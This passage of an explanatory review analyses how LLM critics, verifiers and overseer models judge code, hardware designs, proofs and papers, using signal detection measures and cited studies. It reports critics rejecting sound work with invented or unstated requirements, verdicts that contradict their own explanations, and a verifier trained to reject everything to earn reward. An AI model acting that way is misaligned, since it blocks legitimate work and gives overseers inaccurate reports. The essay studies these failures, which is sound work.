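These eight models barely distinguished vulnerable functions from benign ones to begin with, so a change of prompt could not reduce their discrimination much. Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would give a precision of about 50%. In the comparison of "verify" with "identify", the models' precision ranged from 45% to 52%. LLaMA 4 and Mistral flagged benign functions more often than vulnerable ones under both prompts, so their d′ is negative.

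This limits what the parallel rise in hits and false alarms can show. Across 48 comparisons, including some that varied the code's supposed author or an earlier verdict on it, Shahriar and colleagues found that each extra point of hit rate came with 0.994 points of false-alarm rate. They compare the effect to a volume knob, but if a critic's two bell curves nearly coincide, any change of threshold must move both rates by about the same amount. When the invented neutral reviewer, which discriminated well, lowered its threshold, its false alarms rose by nearly twice as many points as its hits. The experiment therefore shows that asking for violations did not give these models an ability they lacked, but not what the same request would do to a critic that already had it.

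The answer format may also have held the models back. The prompt told them not to explain their thinking, and Shahriar and colleagues concede that the ten-word cap may have constrained their reasoning. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better on the same functions.

Evidence from more capable critics suggests something similar. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six reviewers given a plain prompt wrongly accepted only 1.0% of defective programs. A fuller prompt lowered this to 0.8% but raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%. The d′ was about 3.6 with the plain prompt and 3.4 with the fuller one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that richer prompts changed the mix of errors without consistently improving judgement. Neither result comes from telling reviewers to find flaws, so both support the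 threshold explanation only by analogy.

### How a longer account of the work raises false alarms

A critic's threshold can also change when its instructions stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* used five models as overseers of an assistant that recommends restaurants. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville that was good for budget, food and service. The overseer saw four candidates, several customer reviews and the assistant's choice, and had to accept or reject that choice. In half of the cases, the choice broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the reviews shown always included one that exposed the problem. Every overseer received the same instructions, which said that it was an independent reviewer, that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and that it should check claims against the evidence.

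The experiment varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its choice, which the paper calls a procedural trace. The overseer saw no account, a four-step summary, or a walkthrough of every requirement. The longest version added a claim that the assistant had re-examined one particular requirement. In the flawed cases, this was the requirement that its choice broke. The researchers filled in these accounts from templates, so longer ones gave the overseer more assertions but no new evidence. With 19 tasks and three runs of every combination, they collected 4,551 usable judgments.

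False alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the detailed one, while hits went from 99% to 100%, so the confident account did not lull overseers into approving more bad choices. The threshold c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. Pooled over the five overseers, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%. At these rates, the detailed account would be worth including only if missing an error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

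The pooled d′ is less reliable than it looks, because the overseers caught nearly every error. When a critic catches all of them, z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually add half a hit to the count and one to the number of trials. With the detailed account, the overseers caught all 285 errors, which this correction turns into 285.5 out of 286. With no account, they missed about four, and those four judgments produce the whole apparent rise in d′. If the overseers had caught them too, d′ would have fallen from 3.2 with no account to 2.7 with the detailed one. The hits were real, since in 98% of them the overseer named the requirement that the choice had broken. But the errors were too easy to catch for the results to show whether discrimination held steady.

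The overseers also differed greatly from one another:

| Overseer | False alarms, no account | False alarms, longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

*Beyond Accuracy* treats the two Claude models as nearly flat, since their small rises could be due to chance. It also reports that d′ did not collapse in the susceptible models, but Qwen's rates and thresholds imply a fall from about 2.2 to about 0.7. This fall may not reflect lost ability. Qwen already caught every error with no account, so a lower threshold could add only false alarms, which lower the calculated d′.

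The other reason is that the formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all three. He summarised the inequality as a slope, which is 1 when the widths are equal and ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 in his models. If a critic had a slope of 0.6, just lowering its threshold enough to raise false alarms from 16% to 84% would reduce the computed d′ by 0.8. A fall in d′ that comes with a large change of threshold is therefore weak evidence that a critic has become worse at telling flawed work from sound work.

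Qwen's stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a good choice (an average of 94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9). Gemma's was 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances, so a user could send Gemma's less confident rejections to a person for review. Doing the same with Qwen would hardly help, although Qwen is the overseer where a check is most needed.

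*Beyond Accuracy* also made a change that did help. In half of the judgments, it labeled each review with the name of the restaurant it described, which gave the overseers information relevant to whether the choice was right. Without the names, an overseer could read a complaint about an $80 meal and not know which restaurant had served it. About 60% of the stated reasons for false alarms, or rejections of good choices, were complaints of this kind. The names cut Qwen's false alarms under the longest account from 96% to 65%, and Gemma's from 58% to 30%. Every overseer still caught at least 94.7% of the bad choices in every condition.

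### Experts who know which side hired them

People's judgments can also shift with their role. Studies of real court cases found that forensic experts leaned towards the side that hired them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, points out that such studies cannot show why, because lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them or call only those whose findings help the case.

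The psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues ruled these explanations out by assigning experts to sides at random. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The experts took free training in two standard assessment tools and came back about three weeks later to score files for what they believed was a large legal case. Each met for about fifteen minutes with a real lawyer, who claimed to work for the prosecution in half the meetings and for the defence in the other half. All the experts then scored the same three offenders, and some scored a fourth. Only four guessed that the case was a sham.

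On the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy, prosecution experts scored the three offenders about three points higher on average than defence experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. Results on the Static-99, the other tool, were similar but weaker. The effect sizes reached a d of 0.85, where d (not to be confused with d′) is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time.

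In both Murrie's experiment and the "verify" and "identify" comparison, the material stayed the same and only the assignment changed. The experts' assignment was, if anything, a weaker push than an instruction to find flaws, since the assessment tools had scoring rules. But the files had no known correct scores, so the experiment can't show whether either side was better at telling dangerous offenders from others. It also had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's scores shifted. A model has no employer to please, so a similar result in a model may have a different cause.

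The effect does not always appear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to the defence, the prosecution or the court, and asked how credible a child's allegation of abuse was. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those working for the prosecution did. If critic models behave similarly, an instruction to find flaws could slant their objections even when the verdict stays the same, and rejection rates alone would not show the slant. Otzipka and Volbert also note that Murrie's larger effect came from the less standardised of the two tools, which suggests that a role matters more when the scorer has more room for judgement.

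### When a harsh prompt can sharpen a judgement

Some evidence favours harsh prompts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a post from the University of Idaho, Overton had GPT-OSS rate explanations by four models that had classified the sentiment of 400 texts. It rated nine qualities, such as fluency and coherence, on a five-point scale. At first nearly everything scored well, and the four models' average coherence scores were all between 4.84 and 4.89. Overton then added three lines to the prompt, beginning with "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". Scores spread out more, with average coherence scores ranging from 3.63 to 4.50. Overton concluded that harshness had made the judge more useful.

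The wider spread does not necessarily mean better judgement. Overton had no correct scores to compare with, so the statistical tests show only that the two prompts produced different scores. The coherence ratings give some reason to doubt that the harsh scores were more accurate. GPT-OSS, which Overton describes as a high performer on the sentiment task, fell furthest, to 3.63, while Gemma 3, included as a weak model for comparison, scored 4.31. This does not prove an error, because a model can classify sentiment well and still write incoherent explanations. But GPT-OSS was also the judge, and Overton suspected that it had overreacted to the harsh prompt when rating its own work.

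Most of the sharpening was also in coherence. On the other eight qualities, the gap between the best and worst model grew by less than a tenth of a point or shrank. Overton compared a critical judge with a harsher one, because even the milder prompt contained an instruction to give "very critical" evaluations.

A harsher prompt could still help a lenient judge without improving its discrimination. Take a critic with a d′ of 1 and a threshold so high that it rejects only 2% of flawed functions and 0.1% of sound ones. Its verdicts are seldom informative because it approves nearly everything. If a harsher prompt moved the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves, the critic would reject 69% of flawed functions and 31% of sound ones, and both its approvals and its rejections would be moderately informative. If the prompt moved the threshold the same distance again, the critic would reject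 99.9% of flawed functions and 98% of sound ones, and its verdicts would again seldom be informative. Overton's judge may have started near the lenient end, but most of the models that Shahriar and colleagues tested did not. With the neutral prompt, GPT 5.2 already flagged 86% of the benign functions.

Costs matter too, because a user may want a low threshold. According to a standard result in signal detection theory, a critic should reject work when the likelihood ratio of what it has noticed exceeds

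(share of sound work × cost of a false alarm) / (share of flawed work × cost of a miss)

Suppose 20% of functions have bugs and a missed bug is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. The best cut-off is then (0.8 × 1) / (0.2 × 20), or 0.2, at which the invented neutral reviewer catches 96% of bugs and rejects 49% of sound functions. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is 4, and the same reviewer catches 56% of bugs and rejects 5% of sound functions. An instruction to be harsh can therefore be right for a bank's payment code and wrong for a prototype, even though it makes the reviewer no better at telling buggy functions from sound ones.

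### Telling a critic how much to doubt and where to look

Prompts for critics often combine a stance instruction, which sets how much the critic should doubt the work, with a search instruction, which specifies what it should examine.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, used a strict persona whose prompt ends with "If uncertain, lower the score". This is close to setting the threshold by hand. A prompt for grading Korean essays in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) instructs the judge to assume that the essay has flaws and to give high marks only on clear evidence to the contrary. Neither instruction gives any information about where a flaw might be, and both apply equally to good and bad work.

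For the function that averages a shop's ratings, a search instruction might be: "Work out what it returns for an empty list, for a single rating, and for a customer who left no rating." A critic that follows this will notice more trouble in a function that crashes on an empty list and less in one that handles it properly, because checking the case gives the critic a reason to rule the flaw out. The two bell curves move apart, so d′ rises. But the instruction helps only with flaws that its author thought of. Mentioning an empty list may also suggest to the critic that something is wrong there.

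A stance instruction could work as a search instruction if it made the critic check more. A model that reasons at length before answering might respond to "be harsh" by trying more inputs, and some of those would expose real bugs. This is the best argument for harsh prompts, but the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues hardly tests it because its format left the models little room to reason. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* tested fuller prompts that required more work from the reviewers, but the main result was more false rejections, so requiring more writing evidently does not ensure more checking.

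Research on other decisions shows that a model can become readier to say yes without getting better at judging when it should. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether an action was warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. They could make models readier to say yes by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way. This shifted the models' thresholds for saying yes, with no significant change in how well they distinguished warranted actions from unwarranted ones. Training on the correct answers improved that ability and also moved the threshold. None of these treatments was a prompt, and the models were not criticising anyone's work.

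Dong and colleagues also found that part of an apparent threshold can be a preference for a particular word. When they reversed the question, so that "no" meant the action was warranted, they found that some models simply favoured answering "no". A developer can run the same check on a critic by asking both "Is this function sound?" and "Is this function flawed?" about the same function. If the critic answers "yes" to both, at least one answer reflects the wording of the question.

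A prompt can also make the critic distinguish objections it can support from those it can't. In *Adversarial Review: Structured Disagreement for Grounded Agentic Code Review* (2026), a critic checks another model's code review for false reports and missed bugs. To reject a reported bug outright, it must cite code that contradicts the report. If it has only a "gut reaction", it must use a different verdict, for concerns it can't yet support.

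Most prompts used in practice combine information about what to check with an instruction to be critical. The Wisconsin course guide, for example, gives the critic the specification and also tells it to "Be skeptical". If students find more bugs with that prompt than with a bare request for a review, the specification may account for the whole difference. They could test this by running the prompt with and without the sentence about scepticism, both on code with known bugs and on code that works.

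## How critics come to report flaws that are not there

A low threshold explains why a critic rejects so much sound work, but the critic must also give a reason for each rejection. Researchers have traced the false reasons to the wording of the request, the layout of the answer, mistakes in reading the work, and the critic's training.

### Requests that leave no room for sound work

The most direct way to make a critic invent a flaw is to tell it that one exists. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) gave models a function with the words "It contains a bug" and asked them to find it. The researchers wanted to measure how well models explain bugs, and this wording prevented a model from answering "no bug" every time. The wording suits a test in which every function has a bug, but if a developer uses it with a ratings function that works, only an invented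 bug fits the prompt. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of slanted questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, attributes such errors to reasoning from a false premise in the question rather than giving in to social pressure. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, even a request to identify "potential violations", which doesn't assert that any exist, raised false alarms.

A form with blanks to fill can have the same effect. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), three models reviewed 50 papers using the review form of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The form's field for ethical concerns offers the answer "No ethics review needed", but Qwen wrote a median of 1,089 characters there. Under weaknesses, Llama relied on stock complaints, such as a call for more analysis of the model's settings. Each stock phrase the researchers searched for appeared in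 9 to 37 of Llama's 50 reviews, but in at most 14 of 192 human reviews. GPT used each phrase in at most 8 reviews, so the form alone does not produce them. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) describes reviews with 40 numbered weaknesses and 40 matching questions. One entry reads "Inference speed on different hardware platforms is not provided." That may well be true, but a reviewer could write it about almost any paper, so it is little evidence against this one.

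Asking for the verdict before the reason can also produce false reports. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written, so a model that does no hidden reasoning gives its verdict before it has traced the code. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, several models contradicted themselves this way. GPT-4.1 mini called a sound design buggy, worked through the logic, and then wrote: "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct." A program that reads only the verdict would still record the design as buggy.

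### Mistakes in reading the work

Some critics add requirements that nobody stated. Suppose the shop asks only for the average of its ratings, and a critic rejects the function because it doesn't round to one decimal place. Mahmud's reviewers similarly rejected sound designs for breaking rules about timing or reset style that the specification never mentioned. *SWR-Bench* (2025) examined 100 false objections from a code reviewer built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed 13 to ignorance of the project's own conventions, and others to misreading the surrounding code or the developer's intention. A critic can't simply ignore everything the specification leaves out, because some unstated requirements are real. The shop never mentioned empty lists, for example, but it would not want the function to crash on one.

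A critic may also apply a valid rule where it does not hold. In C++, the keyword `new` normally reserves memory, which the program must later release. A variant called placement new builds an object in memory that the program already has. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) reports that a model warned of a memory leak in a line that used placement new, although the line had reserved no memory.

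Critics can also mistake what the author has not shown for an error. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians, and then models, judge the same 888 model-written proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected about 21% of the valid ones. In 94 of the 95 rejections that the researchers analysed, it was over-strict, treating customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors. Several other models mostly erred by accepting invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs, but also 62% of the invalid ones.

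Whether a gap is a flaw can be debatable. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a checking system rejected a proof that divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The objection was correct under the problem's stated condition, which allowed zeros there. Human experts had accepted the proof because matrices of this type normally have positive diagonals, a convention the system did not account for.

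AI reviewers of scientific papers sometimes report material as missing when it is in another file. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals, records three cases where the reviewer overlooked the supplement. Three is few, but the error is familiar enough that *TADDLE* (2026), a tool for detecting poor AI reviews, checks for false claims that a paper lacks something it contains.

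### Training that rewards rejection

If four in five of the solutions that a verifier trains on are wrong, and it earns a point for each right verdict, it can earn 80% of the points by rejecting everything. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a verifier trained on an unbalanced mix of right and wrong solutions soon tended to call them all false. Training on equal numbers of each fixed the problem.

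Kong and colleagues had a milder version of this problem while building their own verifier. They had asked experts to label the most doubtful proofs, so flawed proofs were overrepresented in the labelled examples. Adding more of these examples raised the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejected from 72% to 80%, but cut the share of valid proofs that it accepted from 66% to 57%. The d′ was 1.0 both before and after, so the extra examples only lowered the threshold for rejecting a proof. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data. After that, the verifier accepted 81% of valid proofs and rejected 77% of invalid ones, which gives a d′ of 1.6. These values are rough because the test had only 94 proofs.

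A reward can also leave out whether the objections are real, as the DeepSeek verifier's first reward did. In all three cases, researchers trained the models specifically as verifiers, so the cases show that training can cause false alarms, but not how much it contributes to those of general-purpose models.

### When a critic must also explain and repair

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen measured how asking a critic for more than a verdict affects its review, and they classified the false objections that resulted. They took over 700 programming tasks from three public collections and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task. Five models judged every program against the task description without running it.

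Each model was tested with three prompts. The shortest asked only for yes or no, another asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, and the fullest asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, a justification and a corrected program. The table gives the results on HumanEval, one of the three collections. Jin and Chen treat a correct program as the positive case, so their false negatives are false alarms here.

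| Model | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation | False alarms, with explanation and repair | Missed bugs, shortest → fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% |
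| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% |

With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o caught four more bugs than with the shortest, but it also rejected 77 more correct programs. Claude's d′, which measures how well it tells buggy programs from correct ones, was about 2.6 with the shortest prompt and 2.9 with the fullest. That difference depends on three bugs, so it may not reflect a real improvement, but Claude's threshold for rejecting a program clearly fell.

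Asking for an explanation made the verdicts worse. The written explanation couldn't inform the verdict, because every prompt asked for the verdict first. The fullest prompt may also have encouraged models to answer "no", since two of its three steps applied only to that answer. That can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o's false alarms had already doubled with the middle prompt, which asked for an explanation whether the answer was "yes" or "no". Jin and Chen suggest that a longer prompt may also imply a stricter standard of review.

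They then sorted 4,190 wrongful rejections by the main reason the model gave:

- In 48%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong or incomplete, often without an example that anyone could test.
- In 14%, it added a requirement that the task did not contain.
- In 13%, it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as stopping one item too early.
- In 12%, it misread the task.

When these models rejected working programs, they rarely complained about style, speed or numerical precision and usually claimed that the programs did not work. The largest category of objection, "the logic is wrong", is also the least informative about causes, because it describes what the model wrote but not why the model wrote it.

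The explanations did not always support the verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation agreed with its verdict. GPT-4o's own answers contradicted themselves 61 times, and in 93% of those cases the verdict was a rejection but the explanation described the program as fine. When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually answered "yes" and then described defects.

Most of these models are old. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 were several generations behind by late 2026, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025. Some rejections may also have been reasonable, because a short task description can have more than one valid reading and the reference program follows only one.

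### Twelve models reviewing hardware

Mahmud's test, from November 2026, includes newer models and uses modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 designs has a specification, a sound module that passes a set of simulated tests, and a buggy module that fails them. In 97 designs the bug is a real mistake by a code-writing model, and in 17 an engineer planted it. Mahmud dropped six other pairs in which the "buggy" module failed only because of quirks in the simulation. If included, those six would have accounted for half of all the missed bugs.

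Each reviewer saw one module at a time and could not simulate it. The prompt asked whether the module was consistent with the specification, and allowed the answers "correct", "buggy" and "abstain". The only part of the prompt that encouraged suspicion was a warning not to assume that code is right because its syntax is valid. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from Mahmud's counts.

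| Reviewer | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 96.5% | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 1.8% | 97.4% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 99.1% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 97.4% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 100% | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 98.2% | 6.6 |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 97.4% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 96.5% | 3.3 |
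| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 96.5% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 73.7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 97.4% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 98.2% | 1.7 |

Together the reviewers wrongly rejected 325 sound modules and missed 59 bugs, 30 of which were Llama's. Eleven of the twelve have nearly the same hit rate, so a test with only buggy modules would have ranked GPT-4.1 slightly above Claude Haiku. If 20% of modules had bugs, a rejection from Haiku would raise the chance of a bug to 93%, and one from GPT-4.1 would raise it to 29%. (Haiku's ratio is imprecise, because it rests on two false alarms.)

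Gemini 3.8 Flash produced one of the false alarms, with a stated confidence of 98%. The module multiplies two four-bit numbers. For every bit of the second number that is 1, it shifts the first number left by that bit's position, stores the result in eight bits, and adds up the results. To multiply 11 by 8, or 1011 by 1000 in binary, it shifts 1011 left by three places and gets 1011000, which is 88. Gemini's objection was that the shift would keep only four bits, which would leave the last four digits, 1000, and give an answer of 8.

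Because the result goes into an eight-bit destination, the Verilog standard requires the number to be widened to eight bits before the shift. Gemini mistakenly applied a rule from other Verilog contexts, where a shift keeps the number's original width. An engineer could have settled the matter by simulating that one multiplication.

GPT-4.1 mini wrongly rejected 61 modules. Mahmud attributed 27 of these rejections to errors about details such as bit widths, state encodings and ports, and 22 to supposed requirements about timing, resets and similar conventions. In another 9, the model objected mainly to valid features of the language, and in the remaining 3 it contradicted its own verdict.

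All twelve models correctly rejected one module that the benchmark had labeled sound. The specification's table required an output of 1 for a certain input, but the reference module gave 0 and still passed its tests. Twelve of the 325 rejections counted as false, including one of Haiku's two, are therefore due to the benchmark's error.

Mahmud also compared real bugs with artificial ones, which change a single operator or value, on 42 of the designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 artificial ones. The reviewers' false-alarm rate barely differed, at 22% and 21%. A test with artificial bugs can therefore make critics look better at finding flaws than they are.

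### Reasoning before or after the verdict

In the main test, the answer form put the verdict before the reason. Mahmud then reversed the order and told the models to trace the logic step by step. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 improved most, by 11 to 16 percentage points of accuracy. To separate the two changes, Mahmud ran these three models with every combination of them. Averaged over the three, the results were:

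| | No instruction to trace the logic | Instruction to trace the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 50% false alarms, 2.6% missed bugs | 51% false alarms, 2.9% missed bugs |
| Reason first | 28% false alarms, 8.8% missed bugs | 18% false alarms, 8.8% missed bugs |

When a model gave its verdict before its reason, telling it to trace the logic did not reduce false alarms, although its answers became about three times as long. Putting the reason before the verdict cut false alarms by almost half, and telling the model to trace the logic then cut them further.

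Part of this gain comes from a higher threshold for reporting a bug. GPT-4.1 mini missed 14% of bugs when it gave its reason first, up from under 3%, and its d′ rose only from 1.9 to 2.0. GPT-4.1's d′ rose from 1.9 to 2.2. Gemma's rose from 2.1 to 2.8 with no increase in missed bugs, so Gemma is the best example of reasoning improving the judgement itself.

The effect is probably smaller for critics in general, since Mahmud picked the three models that had gained most. Claude Haiku's accuracy did not change. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar divide on difficult comparisons, where weaker judges became much less consistent when they did not reason before the verdict, while the strongest stayed consistent. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), which used simple fact-checking, reversing the order of reasoning and verdict changed the accuracy of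 three models by less than three points, and one of them did slightly better with the verdict first.

Asking the same model again did not help. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models, with some randomness in the wording, and took the majority verdict. If GPT-5.4's false alarms had been independent, each with a 28.9% chance, a majority of five would have reduced the rate to about 15%, but the measured rate was 29.8%. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of modules, so it was repeating its mistakes.

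### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critic that raises the same false objection to everything will sometimes reject flawed work, and a test that scores only verdicts will count that rejection as correct. Mahmud therefore audited the reasons behind all 1,309 correct rejections. Two models saw the specification, both modules and the failed simulation, and judged whether the critic had named the real defect in each case. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every reason labelled as a false claim.

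The reviewer named the real defect in 94% of the correct rejections. In 50 cases the audit labelled the reviewer's reason a false technical claim, and the human check confirmed 48 of those labels. For example, one specification required all stored values to change only on the clock signal, but the buggy module could reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module because of a legal way of declaring an output, and neither mentioned the reset. Llama 3.3 did worst, naming the real defect in 47 of its 84 correct rejections.

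GPT-4.1 rejected most of the sound modules, usually reporting bugs that were not there, so its verdicts are weak evidence. But when a module did have a bug, GPT-4.1 usually found it, and 92% of its correct rejections named the real bug. An engineer who checked its objections to a buggy module would therefore generally find the fault.

### Do critics find flaws whatever the quality?

Language models do not inherently find flaws regardless of a work's quality. Two of the best reviewers, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected under 6% of sound modules and caught at least 96% of buggy ones when they were asked neutrally and could answer "correct". The case against taking a critic's word began with the premise that critics object to sound work nearly as often as to flawed work, which is roughly true of GPT-4.1 in Mahmud's test but not of the best reviewers.

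The result has limits. The modules are only 6 to 134 lines long, and most of the sound ones come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, which would make them easier to recognise as correct. Mahmud also did not try telling the models to find flaws. The same model can also behave very differently on another task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11% of sound modules in Mahmud's test, but 68% of the benign C and C++ functions that Shahriar and colleagues asked it to verify. Their prompt told it not to explain its thinking. Mahmud's prompt asked for the answer alone, but the model often wrote out its reasoning first.

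Low false-alarm rates also appear on larger programs. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a web framework, at three levels of effort. The reviewers could run code, and the prompt allowed them to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. They rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or 8.6%. Their main fault was accepting wrong changes, which they did in 290 of 495 reviews.

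Shen and colleagues then had models examine what the 27 false alarms claimed. Most of the alarms objected to behaviour that the project's official fix shares. The study used the official fix as its standard of correctness, so it counted these objections as false alarms even if the behaviour was a real defect. No person checked the models' classification, but it suggests that a critic's false-alarm rate can overstate how often the critic invents flaws.

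## Whether the objections are useful

A Django maintainer might have welcomed some of the objections that Shen and colleagues counted as false alarms, so an objection can count against a critic and still be useful.

An objection is useful if it is true, it is material (the flaw matters for what the work is meant to do), the recipient does not already know about it, and acting on it improves the work. Suppose a critic correctly objects that a shop's ratings function crashes on an empty list. The objection is material if the shop sells new products that nobody has rated yet, and new to the developer if they had forgotten about such products. But the author model might fix the crash by returning zero. Customers would then see every new product with the worst rating in the shop, and the objection would have done harm despite being true, material and new.

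### Training a critic on planted bugs

Early work on critic models focused on whether the models' objections were true and what people thought of them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. They needed people to rate its critiques, but a rater looking at ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or whether the critique has missed a more serious problem.

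CriticGPT's developers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code and to describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also tried each bug on an existing critic and were asked to keep only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the code they had altered, knowing where the bug was. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was rewarded in training for critiques that this model rated highly.

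Raters preferred the models' critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and over 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The human reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the bug, but also more likely to include quibbles and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for every passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that identified more real bugs and reported more imaginary ones. They did not know which balance would help raters most.

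When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as comprehensive as the originals but contained fewer invented problems. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. However, both test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so the comparison does not give a false-alarm rate.

### Errors planted in thirty papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which reported the seven flags per unaltered paper cited earlier, does include a control. The researchers made four copies each of 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 recent machine learning preprints. They left one copy of each preprint unaltered and put a total of 357 errors into the others, with at most four in any copy. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as consistency.

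They tested twelve reviewing systems, including three general-purpose models with two prompts. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines long and explained how to check each kind of claim. In a supplementary test, the models received a 471-word checklist that named the four kinds of error but gave little advice on how to find them. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found and the share of its flags on clean copies that the adjudicators judged clearly false.

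| Model and prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | False flags, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 1% | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, checklist | 53% | 19% | 66% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 53% | 5% | 72% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, checklist | 69% | 17% | 76% | 21% |
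| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checklist | 21% | 27% | 49% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full instructions | 37% | 6% | 51% | 23% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini. Detailed instructions helped the weaker reviewers more than the strongest one, at least on astrophysics, where GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing.

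On astrophysics papers, the checklist, which only named the kinds of error, raised Claude's detection from 37% to about 53%, but nearly a fifth of its flags on clean papers were then false. With the full instructions, Claude kept this gain and its false flags fell to 5%, probably because the instructions explained how to check a suspicion before reporting it. On machine-learning papers, though, Claude raised about as many false flags per hundred with the full instructions as with the checklist.

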